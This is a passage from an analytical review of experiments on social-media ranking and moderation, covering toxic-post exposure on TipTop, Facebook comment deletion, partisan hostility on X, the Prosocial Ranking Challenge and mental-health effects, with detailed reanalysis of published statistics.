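All of these changes are much larger than chance would produce. Two equal reductions account for the 27% fall in toxic views: treated users viewed 14% fewer posts, and the toxic share of those posts was 14% lower (0.86 × 0.86 ≈ 0.73). In a later summary in *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour*, Kalra (2026) attributes the fall mainly to reduced use by people with a strong interest in toxic posts. The 2025 figures don't support that emphasis. Even among the fifth of users with the most toxic baseline feeds, the number of posts viewed fell by 23%, less than the 34% fall in the toxic share of those posts.

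Kalra also reports that time on the platform fell by 35%, from 7.1 hours in the month to 4.6, but this figure is less reliable than the others. The published standard error implies that control users' time had a standard deviation of about 240 hours. With an average of 7.1 hours in a 696-hour period, the standard deviation could not exceed 70, even if everyone spent either no time on TipTop or every hour of the month. Some control users' records must therefore show more hours than the month contained. Time fell by 25% among users with the least toxic baseline feeds and by 28% among those with the most toxic, and the standard errors for both groups are small. The true average is probably closer to those figures.

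### Users with more and less toxic feeds

The random feed gave everyone about the same amount of toxic content, so its effects differed between fifths of users, grouped by the proportion of toxic content in their baseline feeds. The last two columns of the table show the number of toxic posts each group shared divided by the number it viewed.

| Baseline feed | Toxic posts viewed | Toxic posts shared | All posts viewed | Toxic views shared, control | Toxic views shared, treated |
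|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic fifth | +35% | +3% | 0% | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| Second | +5% | −9% | −6% | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| Third | −24% | −16% | −17% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| Fourth | −33% | −27% | −14% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Most toxic fifth | −49% | −34% | −23% | 1.9% | 2.5% |

The changes in toxic sharing are statistically significant only in the top three fifths. The counts used for this table average about 18% more than those for the whole sample, so the percentages are more reliable than the levels.

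Kalra measures how responsive sharing is by dividing the percentage change in toxic shares by the percentage change in toxic views. A value of 1 would mean that both change by the same percentage. The value was 0.08 in the least toxic fifth, 0.69 in the most toxic fifth and 0.73 overall, and Kalra rejects the hypothesis that the overall value is 1 (p = 0.002).

### Exposure, disengagement and behaviour

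Kalra separates the change in toxic sharing into three parts with an identity:

toxic shares = (toxic share of views) × (posts shared) × (toxic share of shares / toxic share of views).

The first term is exposure, the second is engagement with the platform, and the third is behaviour. In Kalra's example, a user is served 15 posts (5 toxic) and shares 9 (2 toxic). With a random feed, the same user views 9 posts (2 toxic) and shares 4 (1 toxic). The table compares this example with the changes in TipTop's group averages.

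| Term | Example, usual feed | Example, random feed | Change in the example | Change on TipTop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 5/15 = 0.33 | 2/9 = 0.22 | × 0.67 | × 0.86 |
| Engagement | 9 | 4 | × 0.44 | × 0.65 |
| Behaviour | 0.22/0.33 = 0.67 | 0.25/0.22 = 1.13 | × 1.69 | × 1.44 |
| Toxic shares | 2 | 1 | × 0.50 | × 0.80 |

The user in the example shares one toxic post instead of two, but sees only two instead of five, so the proportion shared rises from 40% to 50%. Kalra takes this to illustrate how the behavioural response offsets part of the fall in exposure. But the numbers are so small that the rate could hardly have stayed the same. At the old rate of 40%, a user who sees two toxic posts would share 0.8 of a post, so sharing one is as close as the user can get to unchanged behaviour.

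Kalra concludes that reduced exposure contributed most to the fall in sharing of toxic posts on TipTop. The published averages suggest that disengagement contributed more, since users shared 35% fewer posts overall, while the proportion of views that went to toxic posts fell by only 14%. Disengagement also accounts for about 55% of the fall in Kalra's theoretical model.

The behaviour term compares how often people share toxic posts with how often they share posts in general. Control users shared 2.5% of the toxic posts they viewed and treated users shared 2.8%, a rise of 10%. The rate for all posts fell from 7.5% to 5.7%. Most of the 44% rise in the behaviour term therefore comes from people sharing ordinary posts less often, perhaps because a random feed contains fewer greetings and devotional images that suit their friends.

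### Do users seek toxic posts out?

Kalra interprets the 18% rise in shares per toxic view as a sign that people seek out toxic posts when the feed stops supplying them. The group averages imply a smaller rise, because toxic shares fell to 0.80 of the control level and toxic views to 0.73:

0.80 / 0.73 ≈ 1.10.

The two figures differ because Kalra calculates the ratio for each user and then averages the ratios, which gives every user equal weight. Dividing the group averages gives every toxic view equal weight. Suppose one person sees 2 toxic posts and shares 1, while another sees 98 and shares 1. The average of their ratios is about 26%, but together they shared only 2% of the posts they saw. Both figures are valid, but averaging the ratios describes the typical user and is strongly affected by people who saw only a few toxic posts, while dividing the group averages describes what happened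 to the typical toxic post.

The ratio of toxic posts shared to toxic posts seen is undefined for users who saw none. Kalra's analysis includes all 231,814 users, so these users must have been assigned a value, presumably the zero that Kalra gives to people who left. The average ratio can then rise without any change in behaviour if fewer treated users than control users saw no toxic posts. For example, if 10% of control users and 5% of treated users saw none, and everyone else shared 4% of the toxic posts they saw, the averages would be 3.6% and 3.8%, a rise of almost 6%. A random feed could well have this effect, because it shows toxic posts to people who normally see few.

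Even the 10% rise depends largely on who saw the toxic posts. Under normal ranking, many of them go to heavy viewers, who share a small proportion of what they see. The random feed spread toxic posts more evenly, so more of them went to light viewers, who share a larger proportion. The figures for each fifth of users imply an overall rise of 7.9%. The change in audience alone would have produced a 6.5% rise if each fifth had kept the sharing rate of its control group.

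Sharing rates did change within the fifths, rising by 30% among users with the most toxic baseline feeds and falling by 24% among those with the least toxic ones. A simple explanation is that people share a fairly steady number of toxic posts, choosing the ones they like best, so the proportion they share rises when they see fewer and falls when they see more. This supports Kalra's broader claim that sharing habits are hard to change, but the pattern can arise without users seeking out toxic posts.

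The two groups also saw different toxic posts. Control users got posts chosen for their tastes, while treated users got random ones, slightly more of which scored above 0.4. Many posts that the classifier flags are harmless, and the two feeds may have contained different kinds of harmless posts. The most common word in the flagged political posts is "Ram", a Hindu deity's name, which is also common in posts with low scores. The random feed contained more religious content. If it also contained more wrongly flagged devotional posts, treated users could have shared "toxic" posts more often because they liked those posts.

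The search data are the most direct test of whether people went looking for toxic posts, and they provide little evidence that people did. Treated users made 15% more searches per post viewed (0.120 against 0.104), but they also viewed 14% fewer posts, which would have raised this measure by about 17% even if the number of searches had not changed. The rise was also not clearly larger among users with the most toxic baseline feeds. Search results made up only 0.004% of the posts people shared. Treated users each shared about 0.034 more toxic posts than they would have at the control group's rate, but only about 0.0005 posts from search. Even if all the posts shared from search were toxic, they would explain only 1% to 2% of the difference.

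Kalra acknowledges that searching is unlikely to drive the main results. The 2026 summary more cautiously states that users with a strong interest in toxic content "increase engagement with toxic posts they find", which fits the evidence better than the idea that they seek such posts out.

### How much the feed influences sharing

Kalra's theoretical model estimates how far people adapt what they share to what they see:

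toxic share of shares = (toxic share of feed)^θ × (own taste)^(1 − θ).

The parameter θ measures how closely the mix of posts people share follows the mix they see, from 0 (they share according to taste, whatever their feed contains) to 1 (the two mixes match). Kalra estimates θ at 0.16, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.27. At that estimate, halving the toxic share of a person's feed would reduce the toxic share of what they pass on by about 10%. The number of toxic posts they share can fall further if they also use the platform less, since θ describes only the mix.

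The estimate relies on treated users with more toxic baseline feeds having made larger cuts to the toxic proportion of what they shared. But unusually toxic habits tend to drift back towards the average with any feed, which would produce the same pattern, so the feed's true influence could be even smaller than 0.16. The model also requires sharing habits to stay the same when the feed is unchanged. Among control users, baseline sharing predicted later sharing with a coefficient of 0.82 (standard error 0.09) after a correction for noise, where 1 would mean perfect stability.

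### What happens to authors

The studies that measured writing had different results. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that people wrote less toxic text on Facebook and Twitter when an extension hid toxic posts from them, but Grüning and Katsaros found no significant change in offensive writing on Nextdoor. Both teams studied people whose own feeds had changed. People whose posts disappear from other people's feeds might react differently.

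Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied such authors on Facebook. Their data cover 412 million public comments that American adults wrote in English between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1 for the likelihood that it broke Facebook's rules on violence and incitement, a narrower category than toxicity. Facebook hid comments that scored above one cut-off, so readers could see them only by choosing to show all comments. It deleted comments that scored above a higher cut-off and warned their authors. Those with a recent violation also could not post for a day.

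The researchers compared comments that scored just below each cut-off with comments that scored just above it. Two comments with nearly identical scores should be alike in other ways, so a sudden change in later behaviour at the cut-off is probably an effect of hiding or deletion. Some comments below a cut-off still disappeared because users reported them, and other systems spared some comments above it. The team therefore used a "fuzzy" regression discontinuity, which scales up the change in behaviour:

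effect = jump in later violations / jump in the probability of deletion.

If later violations fall by 0.06 per author at the cut-off and the probability of deletion jumps from 10% to 60%, the estimated effect of a deletion is −0.06 / 0.5 = −0.12.

Facebook's action depends largely on a comment's score, which is determined by what the commenter wrote, so the design is not randomised. The comparison assumes that commenters just above and just below the cut-off would otherwise have behaved alike afterwards. That is plausible very close to the cut-off, but few comments lie there, so the team also had to use comments further away and model how behaviour changes with the score. The result applies only to borderline comments, whereas a randomised trial could also cover the most threatening ones. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explain that such trials are hard to justify, because leaving some harmful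 comments up could hurt people and malicious users could exploit the gap in enforcement.

The table shows the estimated effects, with 95% intervals in brackets. A violation is a later comment that Facebook hid or deleted. The first two rows cover authors without a recent violation, and the last two cover threads that had 20 or fewer comments at the time.

| Outcome | Deletion | Hiding |
|---|---|---|
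| Author's violations, next 7 days | −0.117 (−0.151 to −0.084) | +0.007 (−0.011 to 0.026) |
| Author's posts and comments, next 7 days | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | −0.6 (−1.4 to 0.3) |
| Later violations in the thread | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) | +0.02 (−0.10 to 0.14) |
| Later violations by other people in the thread | −0.88 (−1.53 to −0.22) | +0.05 (−0.07 to 0.16) |

Authors just below the deletion cut-off had an average of 0.23 violations in the following week, so deletion roughly halved that number. In short threads, deletion cut later violations by almost two thirds, from an average of 1.5. It had no clear effect in longer threads. The samples for hiding were much larger, enough to rule out a first-week reduction in the author's violations even a tenth as large as the estimated effect of deletion.

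Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that users went back to commenting as often as before but continued to break fewer rules. The evidence is stronger for the drop in rule-breaking than for the return to normal commenting. Over 28 days, violations fell by 0.192 per user, and the interval excludes zero. The estimated change in posts and comments was −2.0, with an interval from −10.1 to 6.1. This interval is consistent with a full recovery, but also with a larger total loss than in the first week.

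The study can't show whether the warning explains the difference between the effects of deleting and hiding comments. Facebook warns authors only when it deletes a comment, but deletion also removes the comment completely and applies to comments with higher scores. The effect on other people in the thread is also hard to attribute to what they read, because Facebook already hid most comments just below the deletion cut-off. Perhaps warned authors stopped arguing, and so did the people they were arguing with.

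There is randomised evidence on messages that authors receive before their post appears. Grüning and Katsaros cite a large trial in which Twitter users saw a prompt to reconsider offensive replies before sending them. The prompt stopped some of the replies and reduced the number of offensive tweets those users wrote later.

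## Effects on attitudes and mental health

In two trials, making Americans' feeds less divisive reduced their hostility to the other political party by about two points or less on a 100-point scale. The evidence on mental health is conflicting. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose when a browser extension hid toxic posts, but well-being did not change in a much larger trial of five other ranking programs.

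### Measuring warmth towards the other party

A feeling thermometer asks people to rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 35 has a gap of 40 points, about the average in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Researchers can report this gap or only the warmth towards the other party, and the two measures can give different results. If the same person later gives their own party 70 and the other party 35, the gap has narrowed to 35 points, although their rating of the other party hasn't changed.

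Surveys often ask several related questions on different scales. To combine the answers, researchers standardise each one:

standardised score = (answer − control average) / control SD.

If the average gap is 40 points and the standard deviation (SD) is 35, a person with a gap of 47 has a standardized score of 0.2. Researchers average several such scores into an index, which they usually rescale to have an SD of 1. An effect of −0.03 SD on this index is small and would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th.

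Hostile posts could lead readers to overestimate how much the parties dislike each other, even if the readers' own feelings stay the same. Neither measure covers such beliefs about other people. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), an eight-week experiment with randomly assigned feeds on Bluesky, participants estimated every week what percentage of Bluesky's content was toxic political content and how much each party disliked the other. Their own dislike of the other party was only an exploratory outcome. Participants had to log in twice a day, so their time on the platform was a poor guide to whether they liked the feed. The weekly survey therefore asked about enjoyment directly.

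### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds by putting posts in chronological order, limiting reshared posts, demoting like-minded sources or removing political advertisements. Stray and colleagues summarise the results as robust null effects on polarization and other political attitudes. They also cite a later experiment in which researchers switched X users between the ranked and chronological feeds and found no change in affective polarization.

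None of these changes selected posts for their hostility. Showing users less from like-minded sources removes harmless posts along with insults, and chronological order moves posts of every kind. The null results are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a program removed only hostile posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* that feeds polarize people through particular kinds of posts, and that earlier experiments changed feeds too broadly to show this. They tested this by moving those posts directly, and published the results in *Science* in 2025.

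### Moving partisan hostility up and down on X

The trial ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices or political violence, and opposition to working with the other side. Piccardi and colleagues counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features. Such posts made up about 11% of participants' feeds at baseline.

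This score measures political animosity, not general toxicity. A calmly worded post could count as hostile if it argued that a governor should ignore the courts, that the other party's voters can't be trusted and that compromise is betrayal. A foul-mouthed complaint about a referee would not count, though a toxicity classifier would probably flag it. The results therefore apply to toxic posts only when those posts also express political animosity.

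After a three-day baseline, the extension changed participants' feeds for seven days. Two experiments ran in parallel, each with its own control group. In one, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it inserted hostile posts, taken from other participants' feeds, that matched the user's political leaning. The table shows the effects with 95% intervals. Warmth refers to feelings towards the other party, and all scales run from 0 to 100.

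| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth, survey after the trial | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth, question in the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger, question in the feed | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |
| Sadness, question in the feed | −3.7 (−6.4 to −0.9) | +4.4 (1.0 to 7.8) |

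Each effect on warmth after the trial is only just significant (p = 0.035 and p = 0.036). Together they are much stronger evidence, because two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as predicted. If hostile posts had no effect, two results this strong in the predicted directions would occur about once in 3,000 trials:

(0.035 / 2) × (0.036 / 2) ≈ 0.0003.

The sizes of the effects are less certain. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. Moving hostile posts down removed about 15 of these from view each day, while the other experiment added about four. If warmth changed in proportion to the number of hostile posts, adding four should have lowered it by about half a point, but the estimated drop was 2.5 points. The interval around that estimate includes half a point. Adding a few hostile posts may also matter more than removing many familiar ones.

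The questions in the feed measured more immediate reactions. In the experiment that moved posts down, the extension placed the question just after a hostile post in the control group's feed. Treated users saw the question in the same place, but without the hostile post above it. The difference in anger therefore includes the control users' reaction to a post they had just read. When Piccardi and colleagues asked about emotions over the whole week, they found no significant effect, so the anger and sadness probably faded quickly.

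Most participants (74%) said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience of X, so they were unlikely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The numbers of sessions, reposts and likes did not change significantly.

### Five ranking programs over six months

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which lasted much longer, Stray and colleagues used a polarization index that combined the thermometer gap with a similar gap in how comfortable people were having friends from each party. They also asked about good and bad experiences on the three platforms, such as learning something useful or seeing something "bad for the world". The table gives effects in standard deviations, with standard errors in brackets. For experiences and well-being, negative numbers mean worse outcomes.

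| Program | Polarization | Experiences | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive qualities up, toxicity and persuasion down | −0.042 (0.017) | −0.016 (0.019) | 0.003 (0.027) |
| Positive qualities up | −0.015 (0.019) | −0.025 (0.019) | −0.006 (0.028) |
| Political posts replaced with ones that challenge stereotypes | −0.020 (0.019) | −0.064 (0.017) | 0.013 (0.028) |
| Political posts replaced with ones both parties would value | −0.011 (0.018) | −0.010 (0.018) | −0.013 (0.028) |
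| News added | −0.044 (0.017) | −0.068 (0.018) | −0.016 (0.028) |
| All five together | −0.027 (0.012) | −0.038 (0.012) | −0.003 (0.019) |

The overall fall in polarization is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02), but the evidence is not strong because the team registered ten primary outcomes. If none of the programs had an effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be about a 22% chance of at least one outcome reaching this p-value. However, polarization was the main target of four of the five programs, so it deserves more weight than an outcome picked out afterwards.

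The thermometer gap on its own fell by 1.48 points (95% interval from a fall of 3.0 to a rise of 0.1), which is significant only at the 10% level. Stray and colleagues describe this fall as equal to about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarization.

The index figure of −0.027 probably understates the effect in standard deviations. The thermometer gap fell by 1.48 / 35.07 = 0.042 SD and the gap in comfort with friends by 0.065 / 1.89 = 0.034 SD. An index of the two, rescaled to an SD of 1, should fall by at least their average of 0.038. The published figure is smaller, so the team seems to have averaged the scores without rescaling the result. This matters when comparing the effect with those of other studies, but it doesn't affect the p-value.

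Stray and colleagues' 1.5 points are a change in the gap between warmth towards people's own party and warmth towards the other party. They consider this similar to the 2.1 points in the ten-day trial on X, but that figure is a change in warmth towards the other party alone. In the Challenge, feelings towards the other party improved by 0.025 SD and feelings towards people's own party cooled by 0.028 SD, and neither change was significant alone. If the thermometer followed the same pattern, warmth towards the other party would have risen by only about 0.7 points. The smaller effect is unsurprising because the trial on X targeted partisan hostility and recruited people with political feeds.

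Both effects are also well below the 5.4-point average that Stray and colleagues cite from a review of attempts to reduce polarization. Most of those attempts were single sessions whose effects may not last, whereas a platform could keep a new ranking program running for everyone.

The programs had no significant overall effect on support for political violence, beliefs about the other party's support for violence, empathy or knowledge of the news. The team reports a rise of 0.062 SD in general trust. However, the question's scale ran from 0 for "most people can be trusted" to 100 for "you can't be too careful", so this is a rise in trust only if the researchers reversed the scale before the analysis.

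### What the program that demoted toxic posts can show

The program that moved toxic posts down produced one of the two significant reductions in polarization, but it also ranked posts by positive qualities and persuasion, and either of these could have reduced polarization.

The natural comparison is with the program that used only the positive qualities. It had a smaller effect that was not significant, and Stray and colleagues suggest that demoting certain content may therefore be important. They acknowledge that the two effects are not statistically distinguishable. The difference between them is

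−0.042 − (−0.015) = −0.027.

Both programs share a control group, so their errors have a correlation of about one third. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.017² + 0.019² − 2 × ⅓ × 0.017 × 0.019) ≈ 0.021,

which gives a 95% interval from −0.068 to 0.014. Penalising toxicity and persuasion may have accounted for most of the reduction in polarization, or for none of it. A trial would need between four and five times as many users to detect a difference of this size reliably. Even then, it could not separate toxicity from persuasion without a further group whose program penalised only toxicity.

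### More time on X, less on Facebook and Reddit

Stray and colleagues report that the five programs together reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.20 minutes, and increased time on X by 0.32 minutes. But these figures seem to cover only the two programs that just reordered posts, because they match the figures for those two programs to within 0.001 minutes. Averaging the estimates for all five programs gives falls of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit, and a rise of 0.13 on X.

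With the program that demoted toxic posts, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.22 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.48 minutes on X. Total time across the three platforms hardly changed (−0.06 minutes, standard error 0.15).

The opposite changes in time spent on Facebook and X may partly reflect chance differences between the treated and control groups. Before any feed changed, treated users averaged 5.6 minutes a day on X and control users 6.5. On Facebook, treated users averaged 11.4 minutes and control users 10.4. The analysis probably counts zero minutes for people who had removed the extension. If this halved every average, the gap on X would shrink from 0.9 minutes to 0.45, and difference-in-differences would show a rise of 0.45 minutes even though nobody's habits had changed. On Facebook, the same arithmetic would show a fall of 0.5 minutes. These spurious effects would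 be as large as the published ones.

This can't explain the result for Reddit, where treated users started slightly below control users and their time still fell, and it doesn't prove that the other effects are spurious. But the published Driscoll-Kraay standard errors may be too small, so the rise on X is less certain than its p-value indicates.

### Anxiety and depression when toxic posts disappear

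Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues measured mental health with two questionnaires that clinicians use for screening, the GAD-7 for anxiety and the PHQ-8 for depression. Respondents report how often in the past two weeks they have had symptoms such as trouble relaxing or trouble sleeping. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the maximum score is 21 for the seven anxiety questions and 24 for the eight depression questions.

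After six weeks, the people whose extension hid toxic posts had more symptoms than the control group, relative to baseline:

| Outcome | Control average | Effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety score | 5.6 | +0.74 | 0.28 |
| Depression score | 6.1 | +0.88 | 0.31 |
| Index of all symptoms, in SDs | 0 | +0.151 | 0.051 |
| Share with at least moderate symptoms | 32% | +12.1 points | 3.5 points |

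The 95% interval for the index is 0.05 to 0.25 SD. The effect was similar during the 2024 election campaign and in a second round of the trial in 2025. Treated users were no more likely than control users to say that their social media experience had changed, so they probably hadn't guessed what the extension did.

People who had toxic posts hidden from their feeds had 0.20 SD more symptoms than people who had random posts hidden (p = 0.002). The random-hiding group had slightly fewer symptoms than people who had no posts hidden (−0.08 SD, standard error 0.08). The harm therefore seems to come from losing toxic posts in particular, or the replies that disappear with them.

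The 12-point rise in the share with moderate symptoms is less reliable than the rise in the index. The registered plan did not include this measure, and the size of the rise depends on the cut-off. The researchers multiplied the depression score by 9/8 to match a nine-question version of the scale and applied that version's cut-off of 10, so an original score of 9 was enough to count as moderate. With a cut-off of 10 on the original score, the rise is 9.3 points.

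The average increase in symptoms is too small to explain the estimated rise of 10 percentage points (interval 3 to 17) in the share of participants reaching the depression cut-off. On the rescaled depression measure, 29% of participants had a baseline score from 5 to 9 and 15% had a score from 10 to 14, so about 4% were at each point near the cut-off. If everyone's score had risen by one point, the average effect, about 4% would have crossed it. The true rise may well be in the lower part of the interval.

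### How far to trust the rise in symptoms

Only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled are in the main analysis, which required them to answer the second survey and to have used the extension. The share who met both conditions was 46.9% in the control group and 1.3 percentage points higher in the treated group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee bounds for this gap would remove 2.7% of treated respondents. If changes in symptoms are roughly normally distributed, this would shift the estimate by about 0.04 SD in either direction, giving a range of 0.11 to 0.19. Dropout is therefore unlikely to explain the result, unless the filter caused some kinds of people to leave and a nearly equal number of other kinds to stay.

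The finding also holds when the analysis changes. The effect is 0.121 SD with the statistical model exactly as registered, and 0.138 SD when everyone who answered the second survey is included.

The size of the effect is more surprising than its existence. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who left Facebook for four weeks gained 0.09 SD in well-being, and another in which leaving it before the 2020 election improved emotional health by about 0.06 SD. Their own extension hid about 8% of the content people would have seen on their computers. It would be odd, though not impossible, for hiding so little to harm people more than leaving Facebook helps them. The researchers' explanation is that leaving a platform has many good and bad effects, which partly cancel out.

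Statistically significant estimates from small trials also tend to be too large. With a standard error of 0.051, an estimate is significant only if it is at least 0.10 SD. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, every significant estimate of harm from a trial this size would be at least double the true effect.

### Loneliness as a possible cause

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues attribute the rise in symptoms mainly to losing the sense of company that even hostile exchanges provide. Their most direct evidence is a rise of 0.34 SD in loneliness (p = 0.003). This result remains significant after correcting for the nine secondary outcomes they tested, but a fall in how favourably people compared themselves with others does not. However, the loneliness result comes from only 342 answers, two each from 171 people in the second round of the trial. The team added the loneliness questions after seeing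 that symptoms had risen in the first round, and mistakenly left out one of the three questions in the standard scale. People from the first round answered the loneliness questions only at twelve weeks, and their difference of 0.07 SD was not significant. The combined estimate for the two rounds is 0.21 SD.

Differences between users also fit this idea. Symptoms rose by 0.17 SD for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 SD for those who mainly used X, but by 0.01 SD for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics more than friendships. The effect was also larger for people who saw more posts from ordinary accounts than from celebrities, companies and news outlets. However, people were not randomly assigned to platforms or friends, so other differences between these users could explain the results.

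The team also suggests that people might miss seeing others fight for their political cause. Symptoms rose among Democrats (0.19 SD) and Republicans (0.16 SD) but hardly at all among independents (0.03 SD), and most of the toxic political posts with a clear leaning favoured the reader's own side. Politics can be only part of the explanation, though, because most of the toxic posts that party supporters received were not political. The political share was 9% on Facebook, and on X it was 25% for Democrats and 34% for Republicans.

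### Why well-being did not fall in the Challenge

Stray and colleagues measured well-being with the WHO-5, which asks how often in the past two weeks a person has felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life. The program that demoted toxic posts changed this index by 0.003 SD, with an interval from −0.050 to 0.056. If both treatments had the same effect on the same outcome, a gap as large as the one between the two trials' results would occur by chance in fewer than one comparison in a hundred.

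| | Mental health trial | Challenge, program that demoted toxic posts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts | Hidden | Moved down |
| Other posts | Unchanged | Positive qualities moved up, persuasion moved down |
| Questionnaire | Symptoms of anxiety and depression | Positive feelings |
| Later surveys | After 6 and 12 weeks | About 8 weeks and 4 months after the program started |
| Sample | 664 people | 1,400 treated and 2,729 control users, of whom about half answered a later survey |

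The most obvious difference is that hiding removed 99% of toxic content from view, while demotion only moved it further down. If the fall in well-being is proportional to the amount of toxic content removed, cutting exposure by a third would lower well-being by a third of 0.151, or 0.05 SD, which is just inside the Challenge's interval. On that assumption, the two results are compatible if demotion cut exposure to toxic content by less than about a third. The Challenge's exposure figures, which would show whether it did, are not yet public.

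Moving other posts up may also have helped. If people felt lonelier because conversations disappeared from their feeds, seeing more personal stories and compassionate posts could have made up for some of the loss. But the program that ranked posts only by the positive qualities did not improve well-being, so there is no direct evidence of this benefit.

The difference between the questionnaires probably explains less, because the two scales overlap. A person can have more symptoms without feeling less cheerful, but trouble sleeping was among the depression symptoms that rose most in the mental health trial, and the WHO-5 includes a question about waking up rested. A broad rise in symptoms should therefore have lowered WHO-5 scores at least slightly.

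Dropout gives no clear reason to trust one result over the other, since both trials lost about half their participants by the later surveys and neither lost noticeably more from one group. Differences in software probably don't explain the different results, because the two teams shared members and built their extensions on common infrastructure. The Challenge's estimate is more precise because its sample was larger, but its treatment was weaker and more mixed. The most likely explanation is that exposure fell less in the Challenge and that the mental health trial's estimate of the harm was too high.

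The brief anger and sadness in the ten-day trial on X are compatible with a rise in symptoms, because a hostile post can upset someone for a few minutes and still be part of a conversation that the person would miss. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also asked about anger in their later surveys, and hiding toxic posts had no detectable effect on it (−0.03 SD, standard error 0.14).

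## Weighing outcomes that move in opposite directions

When the Prosocial Ranking Challenge moved toxic posts down, polarization fell, and participants spent less time on Facebook but more on X. Anyone deciding whether to adopt such a program must judge which of these changes are real and how much of one outcome to give up for another.

### Ten outcomes and one lucky result

Suppose a treatment does nothing and a trial tests ten independent outcomes at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly showing no effect, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

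1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

The chance is lower when outcomes tend to move together, as anxiety and depression do. Two or more false alarms would occur in about 9% of such trials.

Pre-registration limits the problem. Researchers publish a dated plan that names their primary outcomes before they see the results, so they can't later promote whichever outcome happened to change. This works best with one primary outcome. The Challenge had ten, which still leaves a substantial risk of a false positive.

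A registered plan also lets readers see what researchers later changed. Stray and colleagues disclose that they merged two primary outcomes because the questions for both came from one questionnaire. They also explain that their ranking formula has no term for nuance because the classifier mostly responded to comment length.

Combining related questions into an index reduces the number of tests and the noise. Suppose a treatment changes the answers to four questions by 0.04 SD each, and each pair of answers has a correlation of 0.3. The average of the four has an SD of √((1 + 3 × 0.3) / 4) = 0.69, so it changes by 0.04 / 0.69 = 0.058 of its own SD. A trial can detect this larger effect with less than half as many users. But an index can hide a trade-off. The Challenge's index of user experiences includes both meaningful connections and content that is "bad for the world", so a feed that reduced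 both equally would leave the index unchanged.

Pooling the treated groups has similar advantages. Testing five programs separately on seven survey outcomes takes 35 tests, which would produce 1.75 false positives on average if no program worked. The Challenge found four significant results among them. Pooling reduces the number of tests to seven and lowers the standard error for polarization from about 0.018 to 0.012. But the average may not describe any of the programs well. Time on X rose with four of them and fell by half a minute a day with the fifth.

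Researchers can also correct the p-values. The Bonferroni method multiplies each one by the number of tests, which limits the chance of any false alarm. With ten tests, a trial then needs about 70% more users to detect the same effect. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that count as significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and, in the simplest case, computes

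q = p × number of tests / rank.

Stray and colleagues report no correction for testing multiple outcomes. Among their ten outcomes, the fall in user experiences has the smallest p-value (p ≈ 0.0015), which gives a q of about 0.015. The fall in polarization has the second smallest (p ≈ 0.024), and its q of 0.12 is not significant at the 5% level. Polarization would have needed no correction if the team had named it as the single main outcome.

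The rise in symptoms in the mental health trial is more robust. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues calculate that it would remain significant in a family of 33 outcomes, where its p-value of 0.00298 would be the second smallest, after loneliness, giving an adjusted p-value of 0.049 (0.00298 × 33 / 2).

### The price of one fewer toxic post

An exchange rate between two outcomes is the ratio of two effects, and it can be very uncertain even when one of them is well measured. In the 2022 browser trial, the extension hid roughly 3 Facebook posts and comments per user per day, and Facebook lost about 1.5 cents in advertising per user per day, or about half a cent per hidden item. If the true standard error for advertisements is 2.9 times the published one, as it may be with errors clustered by user, the cost per hidden item could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 1 cent. The number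 of hidden items per dollar lost could then be anywhere from about 90 to infinity, because the loss may be zero. It is therefore safer to divide by the more precisely measured effect, which here is the number of hidden items.

The estimates for TipTop are more precise. Users with a random feed viewed 35 fewer posts in a month, 5 of them toxic, so the platform lost six views of non-toxic posts for each view of a toxic one. If people had used the app less but seen the same mix of posts, the ratio would have been twelve to one.

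Kalra also expresses this trade-off in money, as 2.5 fewer toxic posts for every rupee of lost advertising. That figure appears to be about a hundred times too low. At an advertising price of 0.55 rupees per thousand views,

lost revenue = 35 × 0.55 / 1,000 = 0.01925 rupees per user

toxic views avoided per rupee = 5 / 0.01925 ≈ 260.

The paper's estimate of the total loss supports the higher number. Kalra calculates that TipTop would lose about 4 million rupees a month if it gave all of its roughly 200 million users a random feed, which is 0.02 rupees per user. Dividing 5 toxic views by 0.02 rupees gives 250 per rupee, or 2.5 per paisa (a hundredth of a rupee), so the most likely explanation is a unit error. The difference matters because at 2.5 posts per rupee the change would cost 400 million rupees a month.

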